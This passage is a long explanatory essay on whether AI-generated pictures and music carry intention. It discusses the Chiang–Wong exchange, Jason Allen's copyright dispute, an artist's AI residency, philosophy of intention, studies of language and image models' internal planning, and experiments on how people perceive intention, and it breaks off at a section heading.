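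Five days later, *The Atlantic* published a reply, *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, in which Wong (2024) asks what ratio of decisions to canvas size would qualify something as art. By that measure, a Georges Seurat painting with perhaps 220,000 dabs of paint would need 220,000 choices, and Monet would rank below the academic painters whose admirers ridiculed him for taking less trouble. This is a little unfair, since Chiang says that a painter's choices are hard to quantify and never counts brushstrokes. Wong's examples of chance are better. The maker of a Dada collage dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they landed, and Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. These examples show that a few choices can be enough to make art. But Dalí, like Cage, had a reason for leaving the rest to chance, and most people who type a short prompt don't have one.

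Wong also says AI can be likened to a camera. Chiang had already answered this in his essay. He suspects early photography may not have looked like an art because people thought you just set up the camera and started the exposure. Over time they found that photographers had a vast number of choices to make, and now anyone can see the difference between an amateur's pictures and a professional's. Chiang doesn't think a prompt of a few hundred words leaves room for a similar number of choices.

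Chiang allows that a user could deserve to be called an artist if a program accepted tens of thousands of words over many sessions and gave fine control over the picture. The film director Bennett Miller came close to this with DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator. Miller made more than 100,000 images, revising them repeatedly, to arrive at the 20 he showed at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang regards this as a clever misuse of a product that OpenAI designed to save people effort.

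Wong and Chiang disagree less than the two headlines suggest. They differ over how much a user has to decide for the result to be art, and over whether anyone is likely to decide that much. Wong doesn't claim that a generated still life would automatically be art, and Chiang doesn't claim that nobody could make art with a generator.

### Allen's 624 prompts

The best-documented attempt to determine much of a picture through prompts is Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place in digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Copyright Office's court brief defending its refusal to register the picture, describes how Allen made it. He reported entering prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times and getting a grid of four pictures each time. He had the program make variations on one, accepted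 one of those, tidied it in Photoshop and enlarged it. BluPrint reports his estimate that the prompts took over 110 hours, or about eleven minutes each.

One way to count a selection is in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If each of the 624 prompts produced four new pictures, picking the best of them all settles

$$\log_2(624\times 4)=\log_2 2496\approx 11.3\ \text{bits}$$

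Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. By that measure, Allen's final choice specified about as much as two short words. Miller generated about 5,000 images for each one he exhibited, which comes to 12.3 bits per picture, only one more than Allen's choice. Doubling the number of images adds only one bit, so selecting from more pictures is a very slow way to specify details.

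This seems to support Chiang, but bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, not how much somebody means by it. A verdict of guilty or not guilty is one bit, and jurors can mean it very seriously. Allen also kept changing the prompt in response to what he saw, so his 2,496 pictures didn't all come from the same one. According to his lawsuit, which BluPrint quotes, he tracked what every word did and whether its position mattered, and found out which instructions Midjourney tended to ignore.

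The Copyright Office answers that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, and having to try so often suggests that he wasn't in control. That's a fair description of Midjourney, but the earlier prompts may have influenced Allen. Someone who has learned that a certain phrase brings the light in from the left can type it to get that light, while a beginner who gets the same light from the same phrase has been lucky. Practice therefore changes what a person can intend, even when the pictures come out alike.

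Outsiders can't check how much Allen learned, because he refused to disclose the prompts, saying it could be like explaining a magic trick. He told the Office only the kinds of things they covered, such as tone, use of color, composition and era. He didn't claim to have specified how many people are in the scene or what color their dresses are.

### Freeman's insects

In February 2026 the Calgary Public Library advertised a ten-week residency, paying $8,000, for an artist who uses AI "ethically as a collaborative partner." *Artificial Art?* (Sedivy, 2026) reports that 2,809 people signed a petition against it, many of them angry that companies had trained the models on artists' work without permission. The residency went to Freeman. When Heer visited him at the Central Library in mid-August, the screen showed a small part of a huge picture. The visible part showed insects in extreme close-up,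 surreal but realistic enough to convince a non-entomologist (*The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, 2026).

Freeman divides a small image into four and slowly expands each quarter, using a generator to fill in new detail and looking through variations until he finds one to keep. The software runs on his own computer. AI assistants, mostly Anthropic's Claude with a little help from ChatGPT, wrote it to his instructions during the residency, although he had never opened a command-line window before. He told LiveWire Calgary that the model "always wants to make stock photos," and that he tries to push it toward the outliers.

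Freeman used this method before the software existed. In the mid-1990s he arranged collages on the glass of a photocopier, divided the copy into a grid and enlarged each piece repeatedly until the result filled a wall. He liked the odd marks the copier added, and older machines made better ones. The Calgary Public Library's *Using AI as a Collaborative Tool to Create Artwork* explains that he used the copier for pictures of dead animals from roadsides and fields because he wanted people to look properly at things they usually turn away from.

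Suppose somebody else types "surreal macro photo of insects" and saves the first result. A small part of it might look just like part of Freeman's picture. But Freeman can say why there are insects, why the picture is so big and why he threw out the variations that looked like stock photography. The other person can probably explain only the insects, perhaps by saying that they are interesting. Freeman's earlier work also counts as evidence, as Poussin's other paintings did for the blue dress. Heer had gone through Freeman's portfolio and thought the new work clearly came from the same mind.

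Sedivy objects that AI models can't anticipate the aesthetic effects of what they generate, since they have never felt what it's like to struggle with a difficult sentence or picture. That's a good reason not to credit the generator with taste, but Freeman could look at the results himself. He compares himself to a sailor using a wind that blows regardless of his destination, and a sailor can intend to reach a harbor without intending any of the gusts.

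Freeman's pictures contain a great many details that nobody intended. The library gives their size as about a billion pixels each. An artist who started with a million pixels and enlarged every quarter to the size of the original would need five rounds to reach that size, and would have 1,364 segments to accept or reject along the way. That involves far more decisions than writing a short prompt. Even so, each of the last 1,024 segments would contain a million pixels, and Freeman can hardly have had a reason for the bend in every leg.

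### The prompter as a client

A skeptic could say that Allen was more like a collector commissioning a painting than an artist. The collector gives general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one, but nobody thinks this makes the collector the painter. The Copyright Office uses this comparison in its brief and cites similar cases. In one, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do, and in another, a home builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. Courts decided that neither was an author of the result. If the prompter is a client, the artist might be whoever built the generator.

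The comparison fits the client fairly well but the builder badly. A commissioned painter reads the collector's letter, thinks about it and decides what to put in the background. Midjourney's engineers never heard of Allen's opera scene. They are more like the programmers who wrote Koan than like Eno, who set its weights for a particular piece. A builder who made a generator for one work, with one effect in mind, would have a much better claim to supplying the intention. Usually, though, there is a client but no painter, and nobody has a reason for the details the client left open.

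Freeman only partly fits the comparison. Claude wrote the code, so Freeman was a client for the software as well as the pictures. But the procedure the code carries out was his own. He had been using it for thirty years, and the people who trained the image model had nothing to do with it.

### What the Copyright Office and the courts have said

The Office's general position, set out in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), is that copyright can protect generated material only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements." HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control. Prompts work as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

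The Office tested this by prompting a generator for a picture of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* notes that the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, or ask for the human hand that appeared in the picture. The brief in Allen's case gives more examples. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four bunnies, of which several had high ears and at least one looked unhappy. Midjourney warned in its instructions that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake.

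The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as the author of a picture, and a US federal appeals court held in 2025 that an author has to be human. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler's case doesn't settle what a person can claim by writing prompts, but Allen's might. Allen sued in Colorado in September 2024 and was still asking the court to overturn the refusal in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

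The Copyright Office has registered thousands of works that people made with AI, and says that Allen could probably have registered his picture if he had disclaimed the parts that Midjourney generated. Its brief does not cover the image models released since early 2025, which let users revise a picture step by step in plain English. These models are closer to the program that Chiang imagined as an exception to his conclusion. His conclusion and the Office's both depend on how much control the tools give users, so they apply best to a single prompt or to the tools of 2022.

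Copyright also depends on who made the expression, but a person can mean something by an expression that somebody else made, as Chiang's own examples show. A sincere sender of a store-bought greeting card means the words without having written them. Chiang also imagines a student who hands in a five-page quotation because it conveys exactly what she wanted to say. She isn't its author and deserves no credit for the prose, but she may well mean every word. If Allen loses his case, it won't follow that he meant nothing by his picture.

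### Which details a user means

Someone who types one short prompt and takes the first result can intend the things in the prompt and the act of sending or showing the picture, but little else about it. The woman with the swimming pool intends more, including the cracked tiles, the missing deck chair and the restrained mood. Freeman intends his insects, their strangeness and the enormous amount of detail, but few of the individual details.

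The harder cases are accidents that somebody keeps, like the human hand in the picture of the cat. A person who posts the picture without noticing the hand means nothing by it. If they notice it but keep the picture because the cat's face is so good, they only tolerate the hand. But if somebody picks the picture because of the hand and titles it *The Owner*, they can answer Anscombe's question "why?" by saying that the hand is there to suggest a person is living the cat's comfortable life. They intend the hand to be in the picture they display, even though nobody intended the generator to produce it.

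Choosing an accident can make it meant, but only if the person noticed it and kept it for what it does. Follett's view that artists intend everything they accept is reasonable about responsibility, since the person who shows a picture has to answer for all of it, but it counts too much as meant. Freeman's policy of welcoming strange results gives him a reason for having oddities in his pictures, but not for an odd wing in a corner that he may never have looked at closely.

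People can also invent a reason for their choice afterward. A fair test is whether they would still have picked the image without the accident. The person who chose *The Owner* would not have. The woman in the café might not know whether she would have kept her picture if the ladder had been longer, and then it's unclear whether she means anything by the short one. It's even harder for viewers to tell, because the picture looks the same either way. A title can help them, and so could the twenty pictures she rejected, if she had kept them.

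## Whether generating systems have intentions of their own

Most of the views so far assume that the system itself has no intentions. That's a safe assumption for dice and tape loops, but less so for image models that write out a plan before they draw.

Suppose a magazine editor asks one of these models for "an illustration for a story about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work." The model first generates a plan, which includes "a packed brown suitcase by the door, to show that he is leaving for good." The suitcase then appears in the picture. Neither the editor nor the engineers thought of a suitcase, so if there was any intention behind it, it was the system's.

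### What an intention requires

A human illustrator who drew the same suitcase would have a goal, to show that the keeper is leaving, and a plan for reaching it. The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions work largely as plans. They settle a question, so the illustrator stops wondering what to put by the door, and they guide later choices, such as leaving the coat hooks empty. Anscombe would add that the illustrator can say why the suitcase is there. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, thought that the illustrator's reason must include something she wants and must actually have caused her to draw the suitcase.

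Meaning something by the suitcase takes more than planning to include it. The British philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that meaning something requires intending to affect an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognize that intention. An illustrator who hides her initials in the wallpaper for her own amusement has planned that detail, but she doesn't mean anything by it in Grice's sense. Many people would also say that neither planning nor meaning something counts as intention without consciousness.

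A system could meet only some of these requirements. Goals and plans are the easiest to check, because researchers can change a plan and see whether the work changes with it.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for an extra ingredient that turns a mechanism into a thing with beliefs and aims. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you would predict a chess computer's next move by following the current through its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, you rely on what the makers built the thing to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational player. You work out what it ought to believe, given the board, and that it ought to want to win, and you expect the move that best serves that goal. Human opponents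 do this successfully without thinking about it.

Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behavior reliably and in rich detail, and that people have them in the same sense. Even a thermostat qualifies in a minimal way, but saying that it wants the room at 68 degrees adds almost nothing to what you'd know from its design.

The stance also adds little for a simple diffusion model. If someone asks for a kitchen at dawn, you could predict a window by supposing that the model wants to show the light, but you'd do just as well by remembering that pictures with such captions usually have windows. The stance is more useful for the lighthouse. If you suppose that the system is trying to show a departure, you might predict that it will replace the suitcase with a train ticket or a farewell card if the editor dislikes it.

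Even some committed intentionalists take this idea seriously. The arts movement Intentism, whose manifesto traces all meaning to intention, discusses the philosopher Paisley Livingston's example of a parrot in a 2025 essay. A parrot can be taught to say complicated things, but nobody would correct it for saying something false, because it can't explain itself or adapt to feedback. A chatbot can at least appear to do both. Intentism suggests a spectrum of intent, on which highly autonomous systems come close to functional equivalence "even if not philosophically 'real.'"

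Searle objected to this whole approach. He thought a computer had aims only in the "as if" sense in which people say that water wants to run downhill. Relying on behavior alone is also a problem because a machine that looked up every reply in an impossibly large table could behave exactly like one that worked its replies out, and someone taking the intentional stance would treat the two alike. Evidence from inside a system is therefore valuable, and some exists for language models.

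### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it," and the model ended the second with "rabbit." Because language models produce text one word or piece of a word at a time, the researchers had guessed that the model would write without much forethought and look for a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

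Researchers separated a language model's activity into "features," patterns that tend to become active for a particular idea, as it wrote a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the first word of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of that line, which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit.

To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit," and the line ended in "habit" instead. They also tried adding features. One poem began with the moon's gentle light, and its second line normally ended in "night." When the researchers added a feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green." Across 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

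In 1890 the psychologist William James contrasted Romeo with iron filings. If you put a card between the filings and a magnet, they just press against the card, but Romeo finds another way to Juliet when his path is blocked. The switch to "habit" looks a little like Romeo's behavior, because the model found another rhyme when the researchers blocked its first one. The switch to "green" looks more like the filings' behavior, because the model wrote toward "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "light."

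So the model represented a goal that guided its choice of words, which is a good part of what Bratman requires, though only for the length of a line. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. If someone asks why the line ends in "rabbit," we can now answer that the word rhymes and suits the carrot in the first line. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the model aimed to get a reader to understand something.

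### Whether image models follow their written plans

With some image models, users can read the plan. Vercel, a company that sells access to AI models, explains that Google's Nano Banana 2 can send developers its reasoning about the composition before the picture arrives. But the written plan may have no effect on the picture.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) tested this by swapping the plans. They changed only the plan's text and kept the image generator and its random starting point the same. The prompts described a thing without naming it, so part of the task was to work out what to draw. A judge model then scored each picture from 0 to 2. Two of the three systems, BAGEL and T2I-R1, write their own plans. The third, SDXL, is an older image generator, and a separate language model wrote its plans.

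| Text in place of the plan | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty filler of similar length | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| The system's own plan | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| One sentence from an unrelated language model | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.30 |

The numbers are changes from the score with no plan. The plans clearly helped and filler didn't, so the benefit came from what the plans contained. But a single sentence naming the subject, with a few identifying details, did about as well as a plan of more than a hundred words. The sentence appears to do better than the plan for two of the systems, but a second judge model rated them about equal. When BAGEL could already draw the right thing without help, its plan added nothing. SDXL uses only about the first 77 word pieces of its input, and cutting its plans to that length left 272 of 286 pictures byte-for-byte identical.

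Xu and colleagues also wrote plans that specified particular details. Stating an object's color made that color 45 to 58 percentage points more likely to appear, while stating a number helped by only 10 to 17 points. Stating what was on the left and right made almost no difference. Stating that there was no bottle never helped, and with two of the systems it seemed to make a bottle slightly more likely. BAGEL did only a little better when the same details were in the user's request, so the weakness was mostly in the drawing. BAGEL's own plans also specified very little. Of its plans for 20 scenes, only two contained a number and none placed one object to the left of another.

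Going by these results, the keeper's brown suitcase would probably appear, but if the plan had called for "no light in the lamp," the lamp might well be lit.

A different kind of plan works much better. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, studied GoT-R1, which writes a box with coordinates for each object before it draws. The objects matched the planned arrangement in 94% of the pictures. When Gonuguntla swapped the two boxes without changing any words, the share of pictures that matched the user's request fell from 75% to 48%. Swapping two colors in the plan often swapped them in the picture too. Most of the errors came from the plans. The plans had the right arrangement 98% of the time when the request used "on the left of," but only about 54% of the time when it described the same arrangement with "on the right of."

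The two results are compatible, because GoT-R1's training had rewarded pictures that matched their plans, and Xu and colleagues had expected plans with coordinates to behave differently from plain text. Both experiments used fairly small research models, so they don't show how closely the latest commercial products follow their plans.

GoT-R1 also drew better from plans that Gonuguntla supplied than from its own, by up to 13 points, as long as the boxes were well separated. The plans it writes can still be its own, even though it follows supplied plans better. A builder can work from any architect's drawings, and the architect is still the one who intended the windows. If there's an intention behind the suitcase, it should be in the part of the system that writes the plan.

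### Agents that judge and revise

A system can make a plan in one go without being able to notice when the result falls short. Agents can notice this. An agent here is a language model that calls an image generator, looks at the result and tries again. Gonuguntla lists several research systems that find faults in a finished image and then edit or regenerate it. Artists have built similar machines. Chiodo (2024), in *What AI “art” can teach us about art*, discusses Pindar Van Arman's painting robots, which use feedback loops to make many aesthetic decisions on their own.

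Chiodo denies that what generating systems produce is art, because an artist's process involves a kind of "meta-sensemaking" that AI lacks. But Chiodo also explains why these systems are hard to dismiss as mere tools. The people behind them choose a theme, collect data and tune a program, as do people who make a step-counter app. Most theories treat the shaping of the work as distinctive of art, and the people behind these systems leave that shaping to the system.

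Suppose an agent draws the lighthouse, finds that the suitcase looks like a toolbox, and redraws it until the sixth attempt looks right. The agent keeps the same goal throughout, and that goal explains why it rejected the first five attempts. The picture can also fail to meet a standard that the agent itself wrote down. A reviewer could say that the lighthouse picture was supposed to show a departure but looks more like a repair visit, whereas a reviewer of the kitchen picture could not point to a failed attempt at grief.

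The quality of the judging matters, though. In the comparison from *Thinking in Pictures*, two rounds of revision helped Google's model but lowered BAGEL's score. A system that can't tell better from worse is only making changes. Many automatic checks only compare the picture with the request, for instance by counting the objects, which a machine can do without having intentions.

### A plan in someone else's service

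Even a good plan may not count as the system's own. The editor wanted an illustration, and the company built the model to supply whatever its users ask for, which might next be an ad for suitcases.

A human illustrator on commission is in a similar position. The editor chose the subject, and the illustrator may not care about lighthouses, but the suitcase was her idea and she certainly intended it. Someone working for another person can still have many intentions about details. The difference between her and the model shows if you keep asking why. She drew the suitcase to show a departure, because the editor asked for a last night at work, and she took the job because she needs the rent or likes the magazine. The model's suitcase can also be explained by the departure and the request, but after that the only answers are facts about training. The illustrator's answers end in something she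 wants, even though she didn't choose all of her wants.

A better image model wouldn't meet this objection, because it would still be planning on the user's behalf. A different kind of product might, such as an agent that ran for years, returned to its own themes and turned down commissions that didn't suit them. It would be harder to say that all of that agent's aims belonged to somebody else. The objection is sound for current systems, but it concerns why they make pictures at all, so it doesn't show that the suitcase was unintended.

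### Stakes and mortality

Chiang's point that ChatGPT wants nothing is closely related to the idea that a machine has nothing to lose. According to the summary introducing the philosopher Matravers in *There's no such thing as AI art*, a human artist stakes something on each decision, while an AI "stakes nothing, merely averaging out its training data."

The part about averaging is a poor description. Training does pull each prediction of the noise toward an average, but the finished picture is one of very many possibilities, and a plan that specifies a suitcase reflects a particular choice. The part about stakes is more accurate, since a bad picture has no consequences that matter to the model. However, people often intend things with nothing at stake. Someone who doodles a dog during a phone call means to draw a dog. Stakes seem more relevant to why a work matters to people than to whether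 anyone intended it.

Kraatz and Xie (2023), in *Why AI Art Is Not Art*, try to close this gap with an argument from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. When a big dog barks at you, you fear the dog, but you also fear for yourself. Heidegger thought all experience has this double structure. In his view, things matter only to a being that cares about its own existence, and people care about theirs knowing, to some degree, that it will end and that they can't undo their choices. Kraatz and Xie conclude that mortality shapes the intention behind every work of art, so AI can't make art, "not in 10 years and not in 10,000 years."

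An obvious reply is to build a machine that will die and knows it. Kraatz and Xie answer that its expiration date would be an arbitrary human decision that somebody could reverse, and that people would know this and so would still experience its work differently. Their answer shifts the argument from what an artist's intention consists of to how audiences perceive the artist. Audiences may well react as Kraatz and Xie expect, but that wouldn't show that the machine lacked intentions.

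The link Kraatz and Xie draw between mortality and intention also looks too strong. A painter who learned halfway through a portrait that she would live forever might feel less urgency, but she could still make the sitter's hands look nervous on purpose. Kraatz and Xie could reply that she learned to care while she was mortal. That would make mortality part of how people come to have things to say, which is plausible and may explain why a generated elegy can seem hollow, but it wouldn't make mortality a condition for planning.

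Another of their arguments is out of date. In 2022 they wrote that artists can adjust a work as they make it, but that "once prompted, the machine takes control" and the artist can only choose among the results. Google now recommends editing pictures through a conversation, and OpenAI advertises that its latest image model keeps characters and other details consistent from one edit to the next. The mortality argument doesn't depend on how much control the artist has, so better tools don't affect it.

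### Consciousness and creativity

Matravers sets out another common argument in conditional form. If creativity requires consciousness and AI isn't conscious, then AI isn't creative. If art also requires creativity, then AI can't have produced the art.

The argument is valid, but every premise is open to dispute. The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as coming up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, a definition that does not mention consciousness. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that one of his best ideas came to him as he stepped onto a bus, with his mind on other things. But Poincaré was conscious and recognized the idea when it came, so his story shows only that the creative step itself can happen unconsciously.

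The claim that AI isn't conscious is hard to check. Intentism admits that nobody knows how to define consciousness, let alone analyze it. However good the pictures get, a skeptic can therefore still say that the system has no experience of making them. Settling the question would require a better theory of consciousness.

The argument is also about creativity, which isn't the same as intention. Somebody who traces a photograph of a lighthouse intends every line but creates very little. A critic would need a separate argument that intentions require consciousness. People act on intentions they aren't thinking about, as when they drive home while planning dinner, but they could usually become aware of them. The two sides will probably go on disagreeing about whether a system that could never become aware of anything can intend a suitcase.

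### Asking why the suitcase is there

The question "why is that there?" had only a causal answer for the chair in the generated kitchen. For the suitcase, a sentence in the plan also gives a purpose. If deleting that sentence makes the suitcase disappear, then the plan caused it to be there.

The stated purpose may not have influenced the choice of the suitcase. Language models write from left to right, and in this plan "to show that he is leaving for good" comes after the suitcase. The model might have added the phrase as a justification afterwards, because people's plans usually contain such phrases. The order doesn't prove this, since the rhyme experiment shows that a model can represent a later word before it writes the earlier ones. A better test is to change the purpose. If the editor says that the keeper has decided to stay after all, and the model replaces the suitcase with slippers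 by the stove, the purpose probably influenced the choice.

A model's explanation afterward is weaker evidence. The researchers who studied the rabbit couplet also asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and then to explain how it got 95. Claude described the school method of carrying the one, but its internal activity showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

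If the suitcase passes these tests, then "to show that he is leaving for good" is an answer about meaning, because it concerns what viewers should understand, whereas "because it rhymes" was only about form. A viewer who thinks the keeper has just arrived has then missed something, and the plan is evidence against that reading, much as an artist's notebook would be. Someone who thinks intentions require wants or consciousness can still deny that the system meant anything by the suitcase, but they can't say, as they could about the chair, that it was there for no reason connected to the story.

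The plan explains only the details it mentions. If the suitcase has a torn label on its handle that the plan never mentioned, the label is unexplained, like the chair. Magazines also don't print the plan beside the picture, so readers would have to guess which details had a reason behind them.

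## Whether people perceive intention in generated pictures and music

Psychologists and computer scientists have found in tests that people very readily see intention in generated works, even in pictures that a program made from random numbers. Someone leafing through the magazine will probably take the packed suitcase as a sign that the lighthouse keeper is leaving, and may think the torn label on its handle means something too, although the model planned only the suitcase.

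In some experiments, though, researchers ask participants whether a work looks deliberate, and in others they ask who made it. Someone who is sure that a computer made a picture can still think it looks deliberate, so it matters which question the researchers asked.

### Pictures that look composed

Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) reported an early set of ratings in *CAN*, a paper about a "creative adversarial network," which is a pair of neural networks. One generates images, and the other, trained on 75,753 paintings in 25 styles, scores how much each image resembles art and how well it fits each style. Training rewards the generator for images that pass as art but don't fit any of the styles. Most of the generated images were abstract.

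Twenty-one people rated these images, paintings by Abstract Expressionists and paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair, with ten people rating each picture. They rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a statement that they had started to see "the artist's intentionality" and that the picture looked "composed very intentionally." They also rated whether the picture was communicating with them. In two other experiments, people guessed whether an artist or a computer had made each picture. In one they guessed first, and in the other they guessed after answering five questions about qualities like novelty and ambiguity.

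| Pictures | Guessed "artist," asked first | Guessed "artist," asked last | Looks intentional (1–5) | Communicates (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 53% | 75% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Abstract Expressionist | 85% | 85% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Elgammal and colleagues were surprised that the artists did not score higher on intention. They had modeled the experiment on a 2015 study by the psychologist Leslie Snapper and others, in which abstract paintings by artists scored higher than ones by children and animals. Ratings like these can therefore detect a real difference. Toddlers and chimpanzees seldom produce the kind of order that trained painters do, so order is a decent clue that somebody meant it. It is no longer a decent clue once a generator has learned from tens of thousands of paintings what such order looks like.

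The statement's wording is a problem too, because it mentions an artist and so doesn't suit a participant who suspects there wasn't one. It also treats having an intention and composing carefully as the same thing. People were confident that artists had made the Abstract Expressionist paintings but didn't find them especially intentional, presumably because flung paint looks haphazard even when an artist flings it. The ratings may therefore have measured tidiness as much as intention. All three sets scored below the midpoint of 3 for communication, so people were more willing to say that a picture looked composed than that it communicated anything.

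The choice of pictures also helped the machine. The researchers left out Art Basel paintings with clear figures or obvious brushstrokes, since these might have revealed that a person made them. That's reasonable if the aim is to make guessing hard, but brushstrokes are some of the best visible evidence that a person did something on purpose. It's also unclear from the paper whether the differences in the intention ratings are statistically significant.

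The generated images were the same in both experiments, but the share of "artist" guesses rose by 22 points when the question came last. The researchers had predicted that people would answer less randomly after thinking about the picture. Perhaps they did, but the extra thought made them wrong more often about the generated images. Alternatively, considering how novel and ambiguous a picture is, as people do in a gallery, may encourage them to suppose that an artist made it.

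### Pictures made from random numbers

Pictures from a generator trained on paintings might look purposeful because the painters had a purpose. Demmer, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Does an emotional connection to art really require a human artist?*, removed that explanation by using abstract black-and-white images from a program that used random numbers. Demmer says in the University of Vienna's *People Experience Emotions with Computer-Generated Art* that the team avoided any algorithm trained on human images and chose a very simple one instead. The study also used similar-looking pictures that artists had made to convey emotions.

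Before showing each picture, the researchers told the 48 participants that a computer or a person had made it. This information was true half the time. Participants then reported what they felt, what they thought the work was meant to make viewers feel, and what they thought the artist had felt while making it, if anything. They almost always reported some emotion and ascribed some intention, whatever the researchers had told them.

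This is good evidence that people can see intention in a work when none is there, since nobody meant a particular random pattern to be sad. Pictures that look purposeful therefore don't show that AI generators have aims, because if they did, random patterns that look purposeful would show that a random-number program has aims too.

The habit of seeing intention in things probably explains part of the result. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all of them described it as a story about characters chasing and fighting each other. People who see intention in moving triangles can easily see it in an abstract picture, especially one that resembles an artist's work.

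The questions may explain another part, since a cooperative participant who is asked which emotions a work was meant to evoke will tend to name one. A participant who answered "unease" could also have been guessing at what real people wanted, such as whoever wrote the program or whoever decided to show its output in a study about art.

Participants reported stronger emotions for the artists' pictures, and liked them better, even when the researchers had said that a computer made them. So the artists had put something into these pictures that affected viewers regardless of the label. It might have been the emotion each artist wanted to convey, or just skill with shape and contrast.

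One way to test whether people perceive intention in a picture would be to check whether viewers name the emotion the artist was aiming at. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a 2026 review, describes a similar test of music generators, in which 22 people evaluated 75 generated clips, each meant to convey one of four emotions. Energetic clips conveyed their emotion more accurately than several of the calmer kinds did. The listeners could be right or wrong because somebody had chosen the emotion beforehand, which makes this a better test of whether an intention comes through than asking people whether they sense one.

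### The same music from a composer or a computer

Beliefs about a picture's origin hardly affected whether Demmer's participants saw intention in it. An older brain-imaging experiment suggests that such beliefs matter more for music. Steinbeis and Koelsch (2009), in *Understanding the intentions behind man-made products*, scanned people's brains while playing them atonal pieces (music without a home key). They described the same pieces as either a composer's work or a computer's output.

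When listeners believed that a composer had written the music, the scans showed more activity in the anterior medial frontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and in parts of the temporal lobes. These regions are usually active when people work out what someone else thinks or wants. The frontal activity was stronger in listeners who said afterward that they had heard the composed pieces as expressing intentions.

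Since the notes were the same, the extra activity must have come from the description. It's evidence that the listeners were thinking about a mind, but not that they had detected one in the music. Steinbeis and Koelsch concluded that people automatically respond this way to anything that might be the work of another mind. That may be right, but in their experiment listeners needed a sentence about a composer before the music seemed like it might be another mind's work.

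The word "computer" may also have affected listeners differently in 2009 than it would now. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, tested Dennett's idea with brain scans and found that the mind-reading network becomes active when people merely believe they are dealing with a thinking entity, human or not. Only a smaller part of the network, on the right side, responded specifically to humans. A listener who believes an AI music generator can think might therefore respond to its music more as Steinbeis and Koelsch's listeners did to the composer's.

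Atonal music made it easy to believe the story that a computer had composed it. In the first of two studies in Wu and Holmes's *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (2026), 99 Americans heard software-made recordings of six pieces, all composed by people, and guessed whether a person or a computer had composed each one. On a scale from −100 (certain it was a computer) to 100 (certain it was a person), their guesses averaged 29 for a piece by Mozart and −54 for one by Arnold Schoenberg, the best-known composer of atonal music. Listeners who find the music mechanical may not think of a composer unless they are told about one, so the 2009 result might be weaker for a tune by Mozart.

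In their second study, Wu and Holmes labeled piano clips "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" and played them to 300 people. Four of the eight clips were by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and the English composer Albert Ketèlbey. AIVA, a music generator, produced the other four using those pieces as models. The researchers borrowed a question from the 2009 experiment, asking how much the music seemed to be "trying to express something, such as an intention," from 1 (not at all) to 6 (a great deal).

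The paper supplement *AI-Composed Music & Imagined Narratives* reports an average of 4.14 for clips labeled as human-composed and 3.78 for clips labeled as AI-composed. Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the clip made no detectable difference.

This partly reconciles the two earlier experiments. The AI label reduced the intention people heard, as the brain scans would suggest, but the average stayed above the middle of the scale. Listeners still heard quite a lot of intention, like the people who looked at the random pictures. The clip also mattered more than the label. Beethoven's averaged 4.51 and Ravel's 3.51, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the labels.

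Beethoven's clip also scored higher than its imitation, which averaged 3.97, while the other three composers' clips scored about the same as their imitations. With only eight clips, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for real composers. AIVA also started from the composers' own pieces, so a listener who heard some purpose in the Beethoven imitation may partly have been hearing purpose that remained from Beethoven's original.

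The question also makes a high rating easier to give, because it asks whether *the music* was trying to express something. Someone who agrees with Kivy that some tunes sound sad the way a St. Bernard looks sad could give a high rating without thinking that anyone intended anything.

### Guessing who made it, without a label

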